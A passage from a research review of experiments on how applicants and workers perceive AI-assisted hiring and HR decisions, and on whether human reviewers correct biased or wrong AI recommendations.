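A rough calculation shows that error correction poorly explains how much participants valued an appeal. Each percentage-point drop in the wrongful rejection rate made participants about 1.4 points more likely to choose a system, so an appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections should be worth about 21 points when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and about 7 points when it wrongly rejects 10%. Participants valued it at about 15 points in both cases. At the 10% rate, eliminating wrongful rejections altogether would be worth roughly the same amount, if each percentage point below 10% matters as much as those above it.

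The error-correction account could still be correct if participants expected appeals to work less well when the system made more errors. Participants read that an appeal was available, but not how often appeals succeed, and they may have suspected that an employer with a poor system also handles appeals poorly. If they expected appeals to fix every mistake at the 10% error rate but only a third of them at the 30% rate, they would expect appeals to save 10 in every 100 qualified applicants either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have trusted appeals less as errors increased. They also suggest that participants may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

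The results for human decision-makers are harder to interpret. Having a human decide raised the share of people choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% is too large to pass the test for a negligible change, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people valued humans for correcting errors. But the same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points when few people choose an option to begin with, and few chose an AI-only system with a 30% error rate. When the researchers analysed odds instead, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, so they don't conclude that people value a human less when a system makes more mistakes.

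Participants also saw only one error rate for each system, and they could reasonably have taken it to be the rate after a human had corrected mistakes. If they did, they had no reason to expect a human to reduce errors further, so those who preferred a human must have wanted something else, such as respect or someone to hold responsible.

The choices were hypothetical, and participants had to pick one system from each pair even if they disliked both. Appeals and opt-outs also had no drawbacks for them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Real applicants rarely get to choose between hiring systems, and they may apply to employers whose methods they distrust. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 2.85 for belief that employers have the right to use AI in hiring and 3.24 for intention to apply to such employers. About 8% doubted that right but still intended to apply. A steady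 flow of applications is therefore weak evidence that applicants accept an employer's selection methods.

### Perceived fairness in short scenarios

Most earlier experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that researchers vary between groups of participants. For example, one group might read that a manager made a decision and another that an algorithm did. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) used four workplace scenarios. *When eliminating bias isn’t fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reported five experiments, including one with the staff of a large private university. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) asked people to imagine applying for a job that matched their profile. The table gives average fairness ratings from some of these experiments.

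| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Human alone | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, scale of 1 to 7 | 228 in total, online | Assigning maintenance tasks | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| | | Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| | | Choosing whom to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| | | Evaluating call centre workers | 6.11 | 3.39 |
| Newman and colleagues, scale of 1 to 7 | 199, online | Promotions and layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 |
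| | 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| | 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 |
| Lavanchy and colleagues, scale of 0 to 10 | 249, online | Choosing whom to interview | 7.95 | 3.79 |

The differences for assigning tasks and scheduling shifts were small enough to be due to chance. For hiring and evaluation, algorithms seemed less fair than managers. Lee had expected the reverse, because these decisions leave more room for human bias. Many participants wrote that software would miss qualities that are hard to measure, such as personality, or would misjudge a conversation with a customer.

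Newman and colleagues found the same concern. Participants thought an algorithm deciding on promotions or layoffs would consider more factors than managers would, about 7.5 compared with 6. But they thought it would pay less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude towards clients, and this belief partly explained the difference in perceived fairness.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. Researchers often measure it by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which shows how much individual answers vary. In Lavanchy and colleagues' experiment, average responses to a hiring manager and to an algorithm differed by about 1.8 standard deviations. The difference was 0.50 for Newman and colleagues' online participants and only 0.11 for the university employees, who read about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and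 pay.

The university result deserves particular weight because these employees knew that their employer was planning changes to its personnel practices and had experience of its HR department. They rated even a human HR team below the midpoint of the scale. The criteria mattered slightly more to them than who ran the process. Processes based on leadership, attitudes and potential scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those based on profitability, hours and completed projects. However, only about 16% of the employees emailed took part, and the university never introduced the process, so staff might react more strongly to a system that had just cut their pay.

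Two of the experiments tested combinations of human and algorithm. Newman and colleagues asked 189 online participants about a company that was setting annual bonuses. Depending on the version, the company used an HR team alone, an HR team that could consult an algorithm, an algorithm whose results the HR team could adjust by up to 10%, or an algorithm alone. Participants saw the two processes led by the algorithm as less fair than the two led by the HR team, by 0.47 standard deviations. Newman and colleagues conclude that a process seems fair when a human makes the decision with an algorithm's help, but unfair when the human can only make small changes to the algorithm's results.

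However, their main comparison pools the two versions led by the algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the power to adjust results. With fewer than 50 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also limited adjustments to 10%. A manager who can reject a proposed bonus outright has much more power, and people might see that process differently.

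Lavanchy and colleagues measured the benefit of a human decision more directly. Participants rated the fairness of the process at 4.97 out of 10 when an algorithm assisted the hiring manager, compared with 3.79 for the algorithm alone and 7.95 for the manager alone. Having a human make the final decision closed about 28% of the gap between the algorithm alone and the manager alone. If a company already uses AI alone, adding a reviewer should make the process seem fairer to applicants. But if its recruiters now work without AI, introducing AI recommendations should lower perceived fairness, even if a recruiter still makes every decision. Wang and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this loss because every system in it used AI.

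People objected to AI screening even when it got them the interview, so rejection alone doesn't explain complaints about AI hiring. In another experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, 272 participants read that they had or hadn't been selected for a job interview, and then learned whether a manager or an algorithm had screened their resume. Those whom the algorithm had selected rated the process at 5.11, compared with 7.30 for those whom the manager had selected.

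Participants in all these vignettes had to imagine the human from a sentence or two. They may have pictured a "hiring manager" as someone conscientious who reads every resume, while a real one might spend a minute on each and approve nearly everything the software suggests. The scenarios with a human and an algorithm didn't say how long the human spent on each case or how often they changed the result. Participants were therefore rating the idea of a human decision, which an employer can offer without a careful review.

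The vignettes also put participants in different positions. Lee's participants read about someone else, such as an applicant called Alex, while Lavanchy and colleagues' participants imagined being the applicant. Many of the results are old. Lee collected data in 2016, when few people had knowingly dealt with AI in hiring. The 2026 conjoint experiment is better evidence that the preference for a human has lasted, but it measured choices, not fairness ratings, so it can't show whether the gap in perceived fairness has changed.

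### When people take bad news better from AI

Having a human make the decision can also make people less willing to accept it, because they may suspect the manager of favouritism or personal dislike. Organisational behaviour researchers Chao and Choi ran six experiments with more than 2,500 business students and working adults. Participants imagined a workplace dispute, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They then learned that a manager or an AI system had decided for or against them. Participants thought favourable decisions were equally fair whether a manager or AI made them, but they thought unfavourable decisions were fairer when AI made them, and were more willing to accept those decisions and carry on working productively.

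The apparent conflict with the hiring experiments may arise because people fear different things from each decision-maker. In a dispute between colleagues, the obvious danger is that the manager will take sides. When a manager is choosing among strangers' resumes, applicants may worry more that software will miss what makes them good candidates. But the type of decision can't fully explain the conflict, because Newman and colleagues' online participants also thought layoffs were less fair when an algorithm chose whom to lay off, and they judged its promotion decisions at least as harshly.

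In Chao and Choi's experiments, participants reacted better to bad news from AI than from a manager, but this depended on their believing that the AI was impartial. When reminded that algorithms often reproduce human biases, they reacted to both in the same way. An employer that tells staff about the risk of bias might therefore lose this advantage. Chao and Choi recommend telling them anyway, and offering human review and formal appeals, because people may otherwise accept unfair decisions.

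Their results also suggest a weakness in relying on appeals. Participants were less inclined to question or appeal a bad decision if AI had made it. If real workers behave the same way, a reviewer who looks only at appealed decisions will miss more mistakes made by AI than by managers, even if both make the same number.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested how workers reacted to evaluations that determined their actual pay. They built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. Workers had rated themselves on the same scale beforehand, so the researchers could tell when an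 evaluation was disappointing.

Some workers had a human manager, another skilled player. Others had an AI manager that followed rules based on the worker's progress towards the pickaxe. A third group had a human manager who received a recommendation from this AI before giving a rating. The last group had a second AI, which had learned from people's assessments of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Workers rated advanced | Average pay per round | Fairness compared with the human manager |
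|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI recommendation | 31% | 26 cents | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No difference |
| Second AI | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human manager, yet workers thought its evaluations were just as fair and stayed as motivated. Perceived fairness depended more on whether workers got the rating they expected when the manager was human. In the researchers' statistical model, being rated as expected rather than worse raised the fairness score by 0.72 with the human manager, but by only about 0.31 with the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in a low rating from an impersonal system. If so, the social meaning that makes a respectful human decision welcome may also make a disrespectful one more hurtful.

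When a human gave the rating after seeing the AI's recommendation, perceived fairness again appeared to depend on whether workers were disappointed. The human did not always follow the recommendation, and gave the top rating to far more workers than the AI did when it managed alone. Workers rated by the human earned 8 cents more per round than those managed by the rule-based AI, but did not rate their evaluations as any fairer.

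The evidence on disappointment in this mixed group is limited. The researchers found no statistically significant weakening of the link between ratings and perceived fairness, but with about 95 workers per group, they could have missed one. They also describe these evaluations as "ostensibly human", so the experiment doesn't show how workers would react to an employer that openly says a manager reviews AI ratings.

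Workers don't tolerate every AI manager, however. The second AI paid 60% less than the human manager, and perceived fairness and motivation both fell. Its workers may have objected to the size of the cut, how the AI judged them, or both. The players were mostly young men who spent about 40 minutes on the task and couldn't talk to each other. Real colleagues compare their pay, and people may react less calmly to a low rating when it threatens their ability to pay rent.

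### Acceptance by people who use AI

People who make decisions with AI have their own reasons for wanting a human involved, including keeping control over their work. In 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them, even by just 2%, 5% or 10%. The researchers saw this as a way to improve decisions, because people who would otherwise ignore a good algorithm would rely on it more and make more accurate forecasts.

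Newman and colleagues' experiment on bonuses suggests that this kind of limited control may do little to make decisions seem fair to the people judged. Letting an HR manager change a bonus by 10% gives the manager some say over the result but gives the employee none. A feature that persuades recruiters or managers to use an AI tool may therefore not persuade applicants and workers that the tool is fair.

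Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how willing people were to use an algorithm and how accurate the resulting decisions were. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how US high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could choose recommendations from a statistical model or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it as much as they liked.

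In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't change its recommendations and 73% of the time when they could. Even without the option to make changes, they preferred the algorithm to an equally good human. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion. But Sele and Chugunova's participants weren't choosing between the algorithm and their own judgement, as recruiters often do. People tend to give their own opinion more weight than anyone's advice, so the 73% can't be taken as the share of recruiters who would use an AI recommendation.

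Being able to adjust recommendations also made participants more confident in their predictions, but made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points when people could make adjustments and 17.4 when they couldn't. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they didn't target the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations with large errors (at least 26 points off) and 64% of the others, and their adjustments were smaller for the recommendations that were furthest off.

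One likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model, so a misleading profile probably caused both to err. Reviewers who have information that the software lacks might do better.

The loss of accuracy from allowing adjustments was small, so it could be worth accepting if it persuaded people to stop using a much less accurate alternative. In this experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so greater use of the algorithm brought no benefit. Allowing adjustments raised use of the algorithm from 66% to 73% and its average error from 17.4 to 18.0. If those figures stayed the same but the alternative were less accurate, adjustments would improve overall accuracy only if the alternative was off by more than about 24 points on average. The case for adjustments would be stronger if people would otherwise hardly use the algorithm.

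Managers who decide whether their company should adopt AI also care about human control. In *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?*, Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,025 participants in total. Managers saw AI for human resources (HR) as riskier than AI for finance and marketing, and were less willing to invest in it. Their acceptance also seemed to drop when AI carried out decisions without a human checking them first, instead of only supporting decisions. Vendors may therefore find it easier to sell an HR tool if they promise human review, whether or not the reviewers improve its decisions.

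Sele and Chugunova's participants also wanted a human to stay involved, even though they generally liked algorithms. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% answered 100. They had received no feedback on their predictions, so those who had made adjustments could not know that these had, on average, made the predictions less accurate.

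## Experiments on reviewers: do they correct wrong or biased recommendations?

In hiring experiments, reviewers mostly fail to correct biased AI recommendations. Participants in a large US experiment tended to choose candidates of whichever race a simulated AI favoured. HR and banking professionals in a large European experiment paid far less attention to their AI, but they followed an openly discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. In other experiments, wrong advice about candidates' merit misled recruiters, and harsh advice about discipline made people punish more severely.

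### Racial bias with equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to screen resumes for 16 jobs. Eight were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, that paid an average of more than $110,000 a year. The other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid less than $35,000. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes, then pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a work history written for a different job, and the AI never recommended him.

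All the candidates were men. Their names and affiliations, such as a post in a Black student association, indicated their race. The researchers discarded any choice that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice favoured one racial group by two to one.

Each participant screened four sets of candidates, the first without AI. The other three came in random order, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking resumes for these jobs.

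The table shows how often the AI's recommendations and the participants' choices favoured White candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model of 1,526 choices by 528 people.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
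| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendation rates, though this doesn't prove an exact match. These estimates rest on fewer choices because the researchers discarded some early ones after finding an error in the recommendations. When the AI was severely biased, participants' choices did differ from its recommendation rates, but only by about 9 to 15 percentage points.

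Based on these figures, when the AI recommended only White candidates for a high-status job, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each candidate from the other group about 55%. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.58, compared with about 1 without AI. The AI's own list had a ratio of 0, but most of the improvement came from the task design rather than from participants correcting the AI. Participants had to pick three people and the AI recommended only two, so anyone who accepted both recommendations still had to add a candidate the AI had passed over, which would have produced a ratio of 0.5.

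The experiment's main limitation is that the AI never recommended a worse candidate over a better one, so the results can't show how many such mistakes reviewers would catch. Reviewers choosing among four equally good candidates may have used the recommendation only as a tie-breaker. Tie-breaking still matters for outcome fairness, because if software decides thousands of close calls in favour of the same group, that group will get more interviews.

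Participants also had little chance to detect the bias. Each saw only one severely biased list, and an unbiased AI picking two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists could notice a pattern, but only by looking at them together. Recruiters may also be able to search beyond the recommended list, as those studied by Kaya and Bogers can.

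Most participants had little or no hiring experience. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of all the sets they screened, so some probably read the resumes carelessly. These choices were among those discarded, so the close match with the AI comes from the more careful work. Hiring experience did not help predict choices in an exploratory analysis, but an online task can't show how professional recruiters behave in their own jobs.

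### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run by researchers mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail.

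The researchers first collected data on applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in the two countries added up numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict performance in each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

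That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. HR staff decided whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers decided whom to lend to. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The bias was also visible on the screen, which could show two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female".

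The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI's overall grades for the two applicants were furthest apart, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

The table compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI recommended. For HR staff, it gives the average number of sums the applicants got right, and for bankers, the average amount repaid on a loan of 100 units.

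| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR staff: chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| HR staff: recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Bankers: chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and AI recommendations didn't improve professionals' choices. Those who received recommendations would have earned more by following every one, though HR staff with the generic AI would have gained only about 85 euro cents. The software's advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers didn't test it on a separate group of applicants.

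Payment by results also complicates the comparison between the two AIs. The generic AI's recommendations performed better than the fair AI's, so a professional who cared mainly about earnings had a reason to follow the generic AI even though it discriminated. An employer creates a similar conflict if it rewards recruiters for the performance of the people they hire but only warns them about discrimination.

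### What happened to gender and nationality bias

Without AI, the professionals as a whole tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals' bias against Italians remained, even though the fair AI did not use nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that advice ignoring gender counteracts the professionals' own preference for women. By the same reasoning, the fair AI should also have weakened their preference for Germans, so this doesn't explain why it reduced only the gender bias.

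The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. The 2024 paper reports that the AI also turned the preference for women into discrimination against women, but the more detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds that gender bias shrank overall and turned against women among male professionals.

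On either reading, the AI's preference for men worked against the professionals' preference for women. A biased AI can therefore make outcomes more equal by accident if the reviewers have the opposite bias. With nationality, both the AI and the professionals as a group favoured Germans, and discrimination increased. An employer that tests only its software or only its recruiters can't tell which of these will happen.

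Professionals who had said before making their choices that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. The researchers found no sign that prejudiced reviewers used the fair AI as a neutral starting point and then discriminated more precisely, which they had worried might happen.

The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they had read how each one treated gender and nationality. Those who reported relying more on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations. An employer may therefore learn little about how recruiters use software by asking them how much they rely on it.

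### What the professionals thought about overriding

After the experiment, 13 of the professionals gave hour-long interviews and seven joined group discussions. Many saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One interviewee in finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

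This attitude limits what human review can do about bias. A reviewer who has the authority to override a recommendation and can see that it is discriminatory may still approve it because the company seems to want that result. More information about the AI wouldn't change such a decision, although a clear instruction from the employer might.

The interviewees also wanted better guidance on when to override. They believed their strength was judging individual circumstances and seeing how different facts fit together. One described going against a loan recommendation after talking to the customer and judging them credible. In the experiment, however, the professionals saw only the facts available to the generic AI.

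Some of their confidence may have been misplaced. The AI considered combinations of facts, but interviewees assumed that it simply added up separate scores for age, education and so on, whereas people could see the connections. They got this impression because the screen showed a simplified explanation, with a separate grade for each characteristic. Explanations can therefore give reviewers mistaken reasons to override a recommendation as well as good ones.

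The professionals also never learned whether their choices, or the AI's, had turned out well. Several said in interviews that seeing its recommendations succeed would make them trust it more. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test whether this would help. The interviews were with a few volunteers, so they can't show how common any of these views are.

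### Why the two large experiments differ

In both experiments, someone who ignored the AI and had no preference would agree with it about half the time. Relative to that baseline, Wilson and colleagues' severely biased AI changed participants' choices for high-status jobs by about 40 percentage points, while the strongest recommendations in the European experiment changed participants' choices by about 5 points.

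The most likely explanation is that the US participants had little information besides the AI's recommendation on which to base a choice. Their candidates were equally qualified, whereas the European applicants differed visibly in education, income, age and interview score. A professional who thought education mattered most could choose on that basis and ignore the AI.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could form their own opinion. Reading five resumes in four minutes is harder than comparing two applicants on six facts, which takes a few seconds, so a recommendation saves more effort. The Europeans had also stated their own preferences beforehand and seen them in a table with the same format as the AI's. This may have encouraged them to stick to their own criteria, much as thinking about a case before seeing a score seems to reduce anchoring.

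The warning about discrimination probably explains little, because people did not follow the fair AI more often, as they should have if the warning had put them off the generic one. Professional experience is not enough of an explanation either, because wrong algorithmic advice strongly influenced professionals in a French experiment described below.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. A better test would use the same resumes and the same screen, and vary only how much better or worse the recommended candidates were. Other research doesn't settle the question; Wilson and colleagues describe earlier studies, including a 2022 study by Peng and colleagues, as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias.

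The European professionals ignored most of the AI's recommendations, which limited both the harm from the generic AI and the benefit from the fair one. To act as a safeguard, reviewers would have to reject discriminatory recommendations more often than fair ones. Reviewers did not make this kind of correction in Europe, where reliance was low, or in the United States, where it was high.

### Recommendations that are wrong on merit

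In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 French professionals involved in recruitment to compare two resumes for a job as an HR manager. One candidate matched the job description and the other was significantly less suitable. Some participants received no advice. Others received a right or wrong recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional company's matching algorithm.

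Without advice, 35.8% of recruiters ranked the weaker candidate first. The share was 40% with wrong advice from the human expert, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 55.4% with wrong advice from the algorithm.

Correct advice from the algorithm helped much less. The published figures imply that about 32% of the recruiters who received it still ranked the weaker candidate first, compared with 35.8% without advice. Overall, the recruiters rejected about 45% of the algorithm's wrong recommendations and 32% of its correct ones. According to the error formula, review at these rates reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong more than about 42% of the time.

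Recruiters who use the algorithm could even do worse than either recruiters or the algorithm alone. If the algorithm were wrong 30% of the time, recruiters who used it would choose the weaker candidate about 39% of the time, compared with 36% for recruiters without advice. These are rough calculations from groups of about 140 people who all judged the same two resumes. A larger gap between the candidates would probably have made the wrong advice easier to reject.

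Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux point out that automation bias can't account for every wrong choice, because more than a third of recruiters made the same mistake without advice. They also suggest that some recruiters may have assumed the algorithm's recommendation reflected something in the resume that they themselves had missed. That assumption can be reasonable when software is usually right, but the recruiters had no record of this algorithm's accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether it was reasonable here.

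The recruiters rated the human expert's advice as more trustworthy than the algorithm's, yet the algorithm's mistakes influenced them more than the expert's did. They also trusted the algorithm about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. An exploratory analysis gave weak evidence that more experienced recruiters were more likely to follow its wrong advice, so experience alone may not protect against this.

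### Recommendations that are too harsh

Experiments on discipline are rarer. In *Fired by an algorithm?* (Bartosiak and Modlinski, 2022), 76 final-year students of HR management at a European university decided how to discipline five fictional employees. The options were no consequence (0), verbal counselling (1), a written warning (2), suspension with an improvement plan (3) or dismissal (4). Before deciding, 45 of the students saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI trained on more than 1,000 real disciplinary cases. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and made most of them harsher than the judgements of six HR experts.

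| Case | Experts | AI | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| Racism or other discrimination, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, accused but not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

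Students who saw the AI recommendations chose harsher punishments in all five cases. The largest difference was for the employee accused of sexual harassment, whose case was still under investigation. Most students without AI recommendations chose no consequence, while more than half of those with them chose dismissal. The average of 3.03 is almost identical to the experts' choice of suspension, even though many students chose a harsher punishment than the experts did.

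The recommendation to dismiss the employee who stole money matched the experts' judgement and brought the students closer to it, so being influenced by AI is not in itself a mistake. When the AI made the plainly excessive recommendation to suspend someone for being late twice, the students' median punishment remained verbal counselling. They may have found it easier to recognise an excessive penalty for lateness than to decide what to do about a serious accusation.

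The design made it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree, because only students who rejected its recommendation had to enter another punishment. The version with AI also addressed students as if the program were talking to them, while the other version used neutral wording, so the groups differed in more than the recommendation. Students spent an average of 104 seconds on the whole task with AI and 133 seconds without it.

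Managers who know the worker may be harder to influence, but fear of blame may make them reluctant to be lenient. The experiment tested neither possibility, and its sample of students was too small and too narrow for estimating how much AI recommendations would change discipline in a real workplace.

### Whether reviewers notice bias

Reviewers can't deliberately correct a bias that they haven't noticed. To study bias for or against immigrants, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 participants either biased or unbiased recommendations about German and Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. Noticing it may not have caused them to rely less, since people who examine recommendations more critically are also more likely to notice a bias.

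Some biases may be easier to notice than others. In their experiment, Wilson and colleagues looked separately at participants who said the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to them. These participants' choices changed by only about 4 percentage points on average when a severely biased AI followed familiar stereotypes, recommending only White candidates for high-status jobs or only candidates from the other group for low-status jobs. Their choices changed by about 49 points when the AI went against the stereotypes.

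Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. If so, reviewers may be better at catching familiar kinds of discrimination than unfamiliar patterns in new software. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after making their choices. Participants who thought poorly of the recommendations weren't reliably protected from their influence either. When the AI recommended only candidates from the other group for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

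The same experiment tested whether making people think about their own associations could help. Participants took an implicit association test either before or after screening resumes. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. If they sort faster when White people and high status share a key than when White people and low status do, they are assumed to associate White people more strongly with high status. Employers sometimes use these tests in training on unconscious bias.

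Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. They chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between two individual conditions was.

This is weak evidence that the test helps people resist biased AI. The significant pattern concerned job status and task order, with choices made with and without AI combined, so the test may have changed how people chose in general. Participants' test scores also didn't help predict their choices. Sorting racial groups by status may simply have drawn attention to race, or led some participants to guess the study's purpose. If so, a short reminder might work as well, but the effect could fade once a recruiter returned to a normal day's resumes.

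## Experiments on working conditions: what makes reviewers more or less careful

Getting reviewers to check more is easier than getting them to choose better. In hiring experiments, recruiters with less accurate software spent longer on each application, and people who read a warning about software errors looked at more of the applicants' details, but neither group clearly made better selections. The most promising change is to have reviewers judge each case before they see the AI recommendation, though the best evidence for this comes from simulated court cases and other tasks outside the workplace.

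### Better software can mean less effort

A reviewer has less reason to read a file carefully when the software is usually right. Suppose a recruiter thinks careful reading is worth the trouble only if the AI recommendation has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter would read every file carefully if the software erred 25% of the time, but accept every recommendation without doing so if it erred 15% of the time. If careful reading always led to the right decision, the recruiter would make no mistakes with the less accurate software and 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions with the more accurate one.

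In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua modelled this idea mathematically and tested it on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. They earned their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were good enough.

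One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other groups received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and knew how accurate their AI was. Everyone first reviewed four applications without AI, then eight more with AI if their group had it, and learned after each of these 12 whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures in the table are estimates from a statistical model.

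| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly put in more effort, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a 10-point scale that gave more credit for being confidently right. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale, a difference at the border of statistical significance.

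The extra effort also shrank over time. In the first half of the main task, recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 12 more seconds per application than recruiters with no AI. In the second half, they spent about 8 more.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done much better by always following it. The published averages imply that they overrode about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. At that level of accuracy, review reduces errors only if reviewers override wrong recommendations at more than 5.7 times the rate of right ones, and for these recruiters the ratio was about 2.4. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when only maths ability matters, but most hiring decisions also depend on things the software may not know.

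Collins also notes that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two imperfect AIs. One was described as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" with "some". This wording may have affected effort more than the accuracy figures did. The 53% in the table is also puzzling, because it would mean that recruiters caught about 95% of the 75% AI's mistakes, even though recruiters without AI got only 72% of decisions right.

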